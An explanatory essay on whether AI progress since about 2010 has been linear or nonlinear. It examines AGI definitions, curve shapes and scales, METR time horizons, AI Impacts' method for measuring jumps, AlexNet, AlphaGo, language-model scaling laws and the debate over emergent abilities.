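# Has AI progress since about 2010 been linear or nonlinear, and what does the answer imply for forecasting general intelligence?

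## What it means to call AI progress linear or nonlinear

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build computer systems that do what people do by thinking. Since about 2010 most of its advances have come from neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers. In 2012 a neural network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2016 a system built on neural networks beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. From 2018 companies trained larger and larger networks on text, and these language models now write software and solve open problems in mathematics. In September 2024 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released the first reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem in text before it answers.

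People disagree about whether AI progress since about 2010 has been linear or nonlinear, though few dispute that the systems improved. The answer matters because forecasters extend the past trend to estimate when AI will match people across the full range of tasks.

One camp holds that people who extrapolated exponential growth in AI have been right, while those who expected the next ten years to look like the last ten have repeatedly been wrong. They reason that if AI improves faster every year, it must surpass its makers within a few years. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had earlier worked on Go programs, made the exponential case in September 2025. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, he compared talk of an AI bubble to early 2020, when the trend showed that a pandemic was coming long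 before most commentators recognized it.

The other camp sees slow, incremental change in the same years. Sceptics writing in early 2025 granted that training runs had grown, and prices had fallen, at a startling pace. But they thought intelligence had not kept up, with only a moderate step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (OpenAI's models of 2022 and 2023) and another to the early reasoning models. Newer results can test only some of this, because a full test requires deciding which measure stands for intelligence and how far it has to rise.

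### Where the finish line stands

AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). That definition is too vague to judge a forecast by, so forecasters write their own, more precise ones.

A low bar comes from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* asks for a single system that can do four things:

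- pass for human in conversation, at the standard of a contest called the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score 90% on sentences that take common sense to parse;
- reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

A typical college-educated person can do all of this easily, as the question's own text notes. Metaculus now labels the target "weakly general AI".

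The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is far more demanding than the four Metaculus criteria, which a system could meet without being able to do a single office job. It requires a commercial system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

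Other definitions fall between these. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, defines AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. The forecasting company FutureSearch requires only that a system do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and at lower cost than humans. Metaculus also runs a stricter question that requires general robotic skill. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that this question is too strict for anyone who cares about remote work, because robotics lags, but also too lax, because it doesn't test long projects or new scientific insight.

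The wording of a question alone can shift AI forecasts by decades. Katja Grace's 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers asked when AI would do every task better or more cheaply than people, and when it would automate all occupations. The median answer was a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks but only a 20% chance by 2079 for occupations, even though, as 80,000 Hours points out, an occupation is just a bundle of tasks.

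The definition of general intelligence has also changed over time. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recalls the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who in 1970 expected that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Critics often call later revisions moving the goalposts, but Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* has a kinder explanation. When only people could play chess, chess looked like a mark of general intelligence. Then programmers built chess machines using methods that had little to do with general intelligence, and only then could anyone see that the goal had been incomplete. If that is right, today's definitions may have gaps that nobody can identify yet.

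### The shapes

"Nonlinear" can describe many shapes of progress. *Exponential Functions and Scientific Progress* (2023) grants that science is nonlinear in a loose sense, because breakthroughs come in surges, but argues that this does not imply exponential progress. The table lists the shapes relevant here, where *y* is the level reached and *t* is time.

| Shape | Formula | Picture |
|---|---|---|
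| Linear | y = a + bt | A ramp: the same amount added each period |
| Exponential | y = a · 2^(t/d) | The same factor each period, with a fixed doubling time d |
| Superexponential | for example y = b/(T − t) | Each doubling takes less time than the last; this version runs to infinity at date T |
| S-curve | y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | A slow start, steepest at the midpoint m, then flat under a ceiling L |
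| Trend break | y = a + bt until date s, then y = a + bs + c(t − s) | A ramp with a corner: the slope changes and stays changed |
| Jump | y = a + bt until date s, then y = a + J + bt | A ramp with one step of height J |

A trend can also combine shapes. The research organisation Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to four measures of AI capability, including a straight line, a line with an abrupt change of slope, a quadratic and a hyperbola. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added a data point and repeated the process. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best overall on three of the four measures. Together, those lines contain both a jump and a change of slope. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well,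 and Epoch AI declined to name a precise growth rate. With only a few dozen models spread over three years, an abrupt change of slope is hard to distinguish from a fast but smooth one.

### Why the scale comes first

Any curve that always rises becomes a straight line on a suitable vertical scale. The curve reaches each level only once, so some function converts each level into the date the curve reached it, and plotting that function of *y* instead of *y* gives a straight line. The function is a logarithm for an exponential, −1/*y* for the hyperbola in the table, and the logarithm of *y*/(*L* − *y*) for an S-curve. Saying that AI progress is nonlinear is therefore meaningful only when the speaker names a scale and gives a reason for choosing it, for instance that people care about the unit (dollars, hours of work) or that equal steps on the scale are equally hard to take.

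Some features of a progress curve do not depend on the choice of scale. Let h be any smooth rescaling whose slope is always positive. The slope of the rescaled curve is h′(y) · dy/dt. The level *y* is the same just before and just after a corner, so h′(y) is too, and rescaling does not change the ratio of the new slope to the old one. If progress doubled its speed on a certain date, it did so on every such scale. A jump also remains a jump, because a smooth rescaling can stretch or shrink a gap but cannot close it. The size of the jump in years of earlier progress can still change, since it depends on how one extends the earlier trend.

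Rescaling can, however, remove gentle curvature. The second derivative of the rescaled curve h(y) is h″(y) · (dy/dt)² + h′(y) · d²y/dt², and one can always choose h so that the two terms cancel.

Two people can call the same trend linear and exponential without disagreeing, as the best-known series in this debate shows. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimates a time horizon for each AI model, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's main finding is that the horizon grows exponentially. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the horizon before fitting anything, because the series is then roughly a straight line and can be called linear. An exponential curve fitted to the logged series, however, is a double exponential in minutes, with a doubling time that shrinks.

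Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether the logarithm of human time is a good scale, using METR's data on 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. They used item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams, which estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. In their version, the log-odds that a system solves a task equal the system's ability minus a multiple of the task's difficulty. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relation to curve, and found it close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and have the same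 height on METR's chart.

Item-response theory fixes its difficulty scale only up to a shift and a stretch, neither of which can bend a straight line. Anyone who accepts the log-odds formula can therefore meaningfully ask whether ability rises in a straight line on that scale. When the two statisticians plotted ability instead of time horizon, suitably shifted and stretched, the points almost exactly matched METR's. They do not challenge the exponential growth that METR reports, and their fit does not use release dates. But their work undermines the habit of treating each multiplication of the horizon as the same amount of progress.

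### From a shape to a date

To predict a date from a trend, a forecaster needs a starting level, a growth rate, the shape of the curve and a target. Suppose a quantity has gone 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 over five equal periods and the target is 160. If it grows by 8 each period, as it did in the last one, it will reach the target after 18 periods. If it keeps doubling every period, it will take log₂(10), or 3.3 periods. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the next will take 0.9 of a period, the one after that 0.81, and the total will be about 2.7 periods.

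An S-curve can fit the same history. One with a ceiling of 200 passes through 1.1, 2.2, 4.3, 8.3 and 16, and one with a ceiling of 150 passes through 1.1, 2.2, 4.3, 8.5 and 16. Any real measurement would be too noisy to tell them apart, but only the first ever crosses 160. The last column of the table shows what happens if the true finish line is ten times further off.

| What happens next | Periods to reach 160 | Periods to reach 1,600 |
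|---|---|---|
| Adds 8 each period | 18 | 198 |
| Doubles each period | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Doubles, each time 10% faster | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| S-curve, ceiling 200 | 5.5 | never |
| S-curve, ceiling 150 | never | never |

A tenfold mistake about the finish line shifts the arrival date by 180 periods on the linear path, 3.3 on the doubling path and 1.9 on the accelerating path. This may be why people who believe in a steep curve worry so little about the definition of AGI, while it matters a great deal to those who expect steady increments. The accelerating path's shrinking steps never add up to more than 9 periods, so it reaches any finish line, even an absurd one, within that time. Progress therefore can't follow such a curve for the full 9 periods.

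Real forecasts have the same parts. One extrapolation in 80,000 Hours' article starts from annual revenue of about $100 billion at the leading AI companies, growing a little over threefold a year, and treats $10 trillion as a sign that AGI is close. At that rate, the hundredfold increase takes about four years. At the faster pace of 2026, about 5.5-fold a year, it takes a little over two and a half. The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are less certain. Growth may slow as revenue becomes enormous, and $10 trillion in annual sales may not mark the point where AI can do most remote work.

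The sharpest argument has been about the ceiling. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models and put its steepest point in the past, at 6 June 2025. Their curve fits the data much more closely than METR's exponential, but the two were fitted on different scales. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, so every doubling counted equally, whereas Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted the S-curve by minimising error in the raw horizons, where the few latest and largest values dominate. They caution that the two errors are not directly comparable.

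Ge and colleagues also model overall capability as a product of several technologies, each following its own S-curve, with midpoints spread evenly over time. They prove that the product grows exponentially at first, then at a declining rate as the components mature, and flattens after the last midpoint. Language models before 2024 would be one such component and trained reasoning another. In this model, exponential growth lasts only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving. The researchers say that continued exponential growth remains plausible, and that data alone cannot rule out either that or a plateau.

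The Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* replied that the next model released after their analysis landed well above the fitted curve. This is strong evidence against that particular curve but much weaker evidence against S-curves in general, since one with a higher ceiling will pass through the new point. The post concedes that every exponential eventually flattens. To estimate when, it proposes that someone who knows nothing about the causes should give a trend even odds of lasting as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, this gives the trend even odds of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two.

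That rule's reliability depends on the starting date. Someone who thinks the trend changed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, should count from then, which gives about two years. A commenter in *All exponentials are eventually S-curves*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests a more useful approach, which is for anyone who claims there is a ceiling to state the curve's minimum, maximum and midpoint, preferably with error bars. Results from the next few models can refute a forecast that specific.

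### Questions to put to each record

Four questions apply to every series of results. What does it measure, and how close is that to the general ability people want to forecast? What scale are the results reported on, and why that one? Does the series curve gradually, change slope suddenly, or jump? Could the method of measurement alone have produced that shape?

An example from 80,000 Hours shows why the last question matters. An AI agent needs tens of steps to book a hotel online. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes 20 steps in a row about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. Suppose the failure rate per step falls exponentially, halving every year from 40% to 20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%. Over the same six years, the share of completed bookings rises from roughly 0% to 1%, 12%, 36%, 60% and 78%. Someone who tracked only completed bookings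 would see almost no progress at first and then a sudden takeoff, even though the failure rate per step had fallen by the same factor every year.

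## Image recognition in 2012 and Go in 2016: two jumps measured against earlier trends

The two events people most often call jumps in AI are the image-recognition result of 2012 and the Go victory of 2016. To judge whether either was a jump, we need a way to measure jumps and some idea of how common they are in other technologies. AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, worked on both problems between 2015 and 2020, hoping to learn whether AI is likely to reach human level abruptly.

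### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what the earlier trend would have led one to expect, and measures it in years. The researchers first chose a metric, such as the cotton one person could gin in a day, and collected the records set on it. They decided whether the history so far looked linear or exponential, and took the average rate of progress over the stretch that seemed relevant. For each new record they then calculated:

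size of jump = (new record − last record) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the last record

Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, the trend was 2 units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the five years that have passed leaves a jump of 95 years. For an exponential trend, the researchers did the same calculation with logarithms. If they had read the earlier history as growth of a third of a percent a year, the jump to 800 would be about 81 years.

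The group counted jumps of ten years or more and called those of at least a hundred "large". It called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new point fell outside any plausible continuation of it. The formula subtracts the waiting time, so a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress in one day does not count as a jump (AI Impacts, 2019).

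How large a jump looks can depend more on the earlier trend chosen for comparison than on the event itself. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Measured against linear or exponential growth in the size of Royal Navy ships, it was around 400 years early. But the growth of those ships was closer to hyperbolic, and against a hyperbolic trend the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. That trend reached infinity in the late 1860s, so no ship of the 1850s, however large, could have been many more years ahead of it.

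### How common large jumps are

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports results for 37 technological trends (38 in the post's own summary). Ten events, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and nuclear weapons, clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of an extrapolation from past progress. Another five clearly put a trend between ten and a hundred years ahead. A further 48 beat the extrapolation by at least ten years, but the past trends were so noisy, short or sparse that Grace did not find the departure remarkable.

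About a third of the trends contained at least one large, clear jump. That share is a loose upper bound for technology in general, because AI Impacts was looking for jumps. It gathered around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes, then favored the cases that looked promising. Four of the ten biggest events also came from one narrow subject, the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

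The causes varied. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, weight for weight, and in 1945 the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times its strength. They relied on newly discovered physics and on a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was around four times as fast as the best liner. Aircraft had been improving for years, but they couldn't break the Atlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The Paris Gun of the First World War, which fired shells 25 miles high when the previous record was about one mile, may have been feasible for some time before anyone wanted such a weapon.

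Grace's most useful finding for forecasting may be one she calls a quick observation in need of checking. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. In superconductors, for example, the record temperature for conducting without resistance had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year until a new family of materials produced a 140-year jump in 1987. The record then climbed by 5.7 degrees a year. A forecast that treated the jump as a one-off and returned to the old rate would have been far too low.

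Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to remove the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, a list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had seen a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. Guessing that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, he put the share of technologies with a large, clear jump at about 8%. He raised the figure to roughly 30% for AI, but said he had no principled method for doing so.

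One of the AI Impacts researchers objected that Sempere's categories ranged from the broad, such as robotics, to the narrow, such as condoms, and that a broad category holds many technologies, any of which might have jumped. Sempere sorted his list by breadth and found big jumps in 24% of both the broad and the narrow categories, though medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad ones. The overlap between the two studies casts more doubt on his count. AI Impacts had measured eight of his technologies, seven of which he had marked as plausibly big jumps, and had found a discontinuity in only three. Sempere replied that eight is a small number, and that three in eight was close enough to AI Impacts' own share of 32% to suggest that his estimate was roughly right. He had already argued in his original post that AI Impacts' stricter test excludes real jumps that lack good data, such as the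 fall in book prices after the printing press.

A more basic objection was that comparing jumps with earlier trends depends on hindsight. Someone who searches enough old records can find a smooth curve behind almost anything, including a pandemic, but that doesn't help people who weren't tracking it at the time. This is a fair point about being caught unprepared, but a forecaster who is tracking the curve still needs to know whether progress is likely to depart sharply from it.

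Only two of AI Impacts' trends, chess and image recognition, concerned AI, and neither contained a ten-year jump. The rating of the best chess program rose steadily from 1984 to 2018. AI Impacts found a single four-year jump, in 2008, which occurred partly because the organisers of the rating list had introduced new hardware.

### AlexNet and the ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million labelled pictures. From 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest on a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training pictures. A program made five guesses for each test picture, and it counted as an error if none was right. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the winning results up to 2014. The 2015 figure comes from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), written by that year's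 winners.

| Year | Winner | Error | Cut from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC, with hand-designed features | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | Xerox, with hand-designed features | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, a neural network | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai, neural networks | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, a neural network | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet, neural networks | 3.57% | 47% |

The winning programs of 2010 and 2011 used hand-written rules to turn a picture into a list of features, such as the directions of edges in each patch, then compressed the list and trained a simple classifier on it. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, used a neural network instead. The network, now known as AlexNet, had 60 million adjustable numbers and learned directly from the colour values of the pixels. They trained it on graphics processors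 (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once, and used a new technique called dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it doesn't just memorise the examples. The runner-up that year, which still used hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2%. By 2014 almost every team used neural networks.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found that AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the earlier trend. The error rate had been falling by 2.4 percentage points a year, and AlexNet cut it by 9.4 points. That is 3.9 years of progress in one year, which put AlexNet about three years ahead. The researchers thought the raw error rate was a poor scale, since cutting it from 50% to 49% is surely easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. They preferred to use the logarithm of the error rate, which puts AlexNet four years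 ahead, or the reciprocal, which puts it six years ahead.

All three figures rest on a single interval, from 2010 to 2011. AI Impacts calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous", and the contest's image categories changed in both 2011 and 2012. A small change in the baseline can also change the result a lot. The best program with hand-designed features in 2012 did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, so the older methods took two years rather than one to make their 2.4 points of progress. Halving the earlier rate to reflect this roughly doubles the jump.

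| Scale | Earlier rate from 2010–11 | Earlier rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 3 years | 7 years |
| Logarithm of error | 4 years | 9 years |
| Reciprocal of error | 6 years | 12 years |

On the last line, AlexNet's jump exceeds the ten-year threshold but falls far short of a hundred years. The record is too short to call the jump robust.

The years after 2012 are more informative. The winning error in 2015 was 3.57%, whereas it would have been about 12.6% if the error had gone back to falling by 9% a year after AlexNet. With only one result a year, nobody can tell whether 2012 was a separate jump or the first year of a steeper trend. But the trend certainly changed, and most of the lead over the old trend by 2015 came after AlexNet. Progress slowed as the error neared zero. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives 2.25% for 2017, when the organisers retired the classification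 contest.

AlexNet's jump came from a change in method. Three people at a university made it without unusual spending, and GPUs alone can't explain the result, because a team from Amsterdam had already used one to train a more traditional program for the 2011 contest. The basic idea wasn't new either, since Yann LeCun and colleagues had proposed a network of the same family in 1998. By 2012, labelled images and fast chips had become plentiful enough for the idea to work at this scale. Much like the aircraft of 1919, the technology had been improving for some time but appeared in the record only once it was good enough to win.

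### AlphaGo and the record of Go programs

AI crossed the range of human performance much faster in image recognition than in Go. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained volunteers had a median error of 19%, against 5.1% for a trained annotator, and programs went from the first level to the second in three years. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that Go programs took more than thirty years to cross the human range, from before 1987 to 2017. The 2016 victory looked sudden, but it came near the end of that long period of improvement.

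Google's DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Earlier programs chose moves by playing out thousands of semi-random games from the current position and counting the wins. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo added two kinds of neural network to this search. A policy network, trained on 30 million positions from human games, picked out a few moves worth considering. A value network estimated who would win from the position alone, so AlphaGo didn't have to rely only on playing games to the end. To train the value network, DeepMind made a stronger copy of the policy network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, then used games played by that copy as training data.

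Amateur Go ranks run from 30 kyu, for beginners, up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan up to 7 dan. Professionals have separate dan ranks. The program Zen had reached 5 dan on the main Go server by 2011. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen reached 7 dan, while a program from Facebook was at 5 dan. Silver and colleagues compared programs using Elo points. On this scale, a player with a 230-point lead, equivalent to about one amateur dan, wins 79% of games.

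On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. Such a lopsided score is a poor measure of the gap in strength, so DeepMind also gave the opponents four free moves at the start. AlphaGo still won 77% of those games against Crazy Stone, one of the two strongest commercial programs. Each free move is worth roughly one rank, so winning that often despite the handicap made AlphaGo about five ranks better. The version that played Fan Hui ran on many machines and beat the single-machine version 77% of the time, which made it nearly one rank stronger still.

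AI Impacts did not include Go among its trends, but its method gives a rough answer for Go too. Programs were already past 30 kyu by 1987 and reached 5 dan, 34 ranks above 30 kyu, in 2011, so they gained at most 1.4 ranks a year over that period. Judging by Zen, progress then slowed to about half a rank a year.

| Earlier pace | One machine (5 ranks ahead) | Many machines (6 ranks ahead) |
|---|---|---|
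| 1.4 ranks a year | 3.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 0.5 ranks a year | 10 years | 12 years |

Subtracting the time since the previous record would shorten each figure a little. The inputs are crude because ranks near the top of the scale seem to be closer together than lower ones, and the record mixes very different machines. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* warns that its data range from a 2014 event on two-core laptops to AlphaGo's 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs.

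That range of hardware is the main reason to reduce the estimate of the jump. Miles Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written on the eve of the match with Lee Sedol, examined how AlphaGo's strength depended on its hardware. The version with a single GPU rated around 2,200 Elo points, only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen and possibly no better than the newest Zen. The largest version, with 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs, rated well over 3,000. Crazy Stone used no GPUs. Hardware alone therefore supplied more than 800 points, or about three and a half of the six ranks. The remaining two or so ranks are worth between one and a half and four years of earlier progress. Brundage would also discount the jump for effort, since DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on the project when Go programs usually came from very small teams.

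This subtraction may overstate hardware's contribution, because it assumes that the older programs could have used the same machines equally well. DeepMind's networks made so many GPUs useful in the first place. One result from Silver and colleagues helps separate the effect of the networks from that of the hardware. Playing without search, and so with very little computing per move, the stronger version of their policy network won 85% of games against Pachi, a program of about 2 dan. The best earlier network of that type had won 11%. The difference is about 660 Elo points, or nearly three ranks, and it came from better networks and better training. DeepMind probably also used more computing for training. New ideas and extra hardware thus seem to have contributed amounts of the same order.

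Experts' forecasts give a similar picture. DeepMind's paper says that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away, and Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had told *Wired* the same. But no one had surveyed the field properly, and other forecasts were closer. Michael Bowling, who led the work that essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years off. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had predicted it within four years by extending the trend, and he was off by about a year. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo came perhaps "a few years ahead of schedule", but he doubted that it was ahead of a trend properly adjusted for effort, data and hardware.

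Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI may advance abruptly, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same facts. In a passage that *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes, he grants that AlphaGo contained little that was new compared with earlier AI, but points out that it still broke the trend in Go. He adds that the technical steps leading up to it would not have appeared as a smooth climb on a graph of Go-playing ability. He is right that a graph of Go ratings did not show how large the step would be, but it also did not show how much effort was going into the problem. The ratings were not the only evidence. At a gathering about a year earlier, specialists in game-playing AI had agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress in Go.

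As with AlexNet, gains continued after the first success. In October 2017 DeepMind presented a version of AlphaGo that had learned entirely from games against itself. It won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player that May. That score corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points, or one and a half ranks, in five months.

AlphaGo combined a new method with a large increase in resources, whereas AlexNet's jump came mainly from its method. The difference matters for prediction because available money limits the jumps that spending can cause, while no comparable limit applies to new ideas. During the argument over Sempere's count, one participant imagined a secret government project that had spent $1 trillion on AI when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. Even that ten-thousandfold gap would have equaled slightly under four years of progress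 at the rate the computing behind the largest AI systems had been growing.

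## Language models: how prediction error fell from 2018 to 2026

The ImageNet and Go records count right answers and won games. Language models also have a more basic record, which is how badly they predict text. A language model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and before each one it gives every possible next token a probability. To score the model, researchers take the logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, average these over the passage and reverse the sign:

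log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Researchers also call this the loss, and lower is better. A model that narrows the next token down to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10 and a log-perplexity of ln 10, or about 2.3. A model that always predicted the next token correctly and with certainty would score 0, but no model can do this because most sentences can continue in more than one way. Every kind of text therefore has a minimum loss above zero, though nobody knows exactly what it is.

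Developers also try to reduce the loss during pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, by adjusting the network's internal numbers to predict an enormous body of text. They then measure the loss on held-out text, which is not in the training data.

The early gains were large. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, the best published perplexity in 2018 was about 47. OpenAI's GPT-2 reached about 36 in 2019, and GPT-3 reached 20.5 in 2020. The natural logarithm of perplexity fell by 0.26 in the first step and 0.56 in the second. Most of GPT-3's gain came from its size. It had 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

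### What each step down costs

Kaplan and colleagues (2020), a team mostly at OpenAI, worked out how the loss depends on resources in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that the loss followed simple power laws, some of which held over more than seven powers of ten. For computing, the law was roughly

L = (C₀/C)^0.05

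where *C* is the computing spent on training, divided sensibly between a bigger network and more text, and C₀ is a constant. Because the exponent is so small, ten times the computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the computing, which is about a million.

Under this law, each equal reduction in prediction error requires multiplying the computing used by a larger factor than the last. Going from 3.0 to 2.9 takes twice the computing, from 2.0 to 1.9 takes 2.8 times as much, and from 1.0 to 0.9 takes eight times as much. If computing grows fourfold every year, the error falls by only about 7% a year. The same history can therefore look exponential when measured by computing and close to linear when measured by prediction error.

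Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, revised the law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of parameters, *N*, and the number of training tokens, *D*:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the estimated floor for the text used. The second term is the error from having a finite network, and the third is the error from having finite data. The computing needed for training, *C*, is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*. If a developer enlarges only the network, the data term does not shrink, and extra computing soon reduces the loss very little. If the developer splits the computing optimally between network size and data, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to *C*^(−0.154), where the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 ÷ (0.34 + 0.28). Ten times the computing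 then removes about 30% of that part, and halving it takes about 90 times the computing.

Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any extra computing to train a bigger network, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found that the network and the data should grow at the same rate. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It used the same amount of computing as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the text, and it did better across a wide range of tests. A scaling law thus describes how loss falls as computing increases under one training method, and a better method can lower the loss without extra computing.

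Better data can also lower prediction error. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At their largest computing budget, the improvement in data over those years reduced error as much as using 12 times the computing would have, and the improvement in model design as much as 3.7 times. Their models were tiny by commercial standards, so the relative contributions may differ at the largest scale. But extrapolating prediction error from computing alone leaves out improvements in both data and model design.

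### The dispute over emergent abilities

A smooth fall in loss doesn't guarantee that models' abilities improve smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small models failed almost completely and larger ones succeeded. It called such abilities emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them by extending the small models' results. Versions of GPT-3 could barely add three-digit numbers until they reached about 13 billion parameters, when their scores rose sharply. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while those with 70 billion or more did far better.

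Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that new abilities often seem to appear suddenly because of how answers are scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it earns credit with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting each token right | Log-perplexity on the answer | Ten-token answers fully right | Hundred-token answers fully right |
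|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.36 | 3% | about 0% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% | 37% |

This is the same compounding as in the hotel-booking example. Someone who saw only the third column would report that the ability appears between 70% and 90%, but with longer questions the same models would seem to gain it much later.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic, counting how many tokens separated each answer from the right one. Scored this way, performance rose gradually instead of suddenly. On larger test sets, the small models did slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, the team found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities occurred under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. They also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks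 by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had warned that exact-match scoring might hide gradual gains, and they showed that on several tasks the loss fell while the score stayed at chance.

The reply explains much of the suddenness in published graphs. It is much less useful for forecasting, partly because all-or-nothing scoring often suits the task. A program with one wrong line in ten doesn't run, and a proof with a gap doesn't establish its result. An employer who wants finished work will see the model's value rise suddenly, even if its chance of getting each token right has risen steadily.

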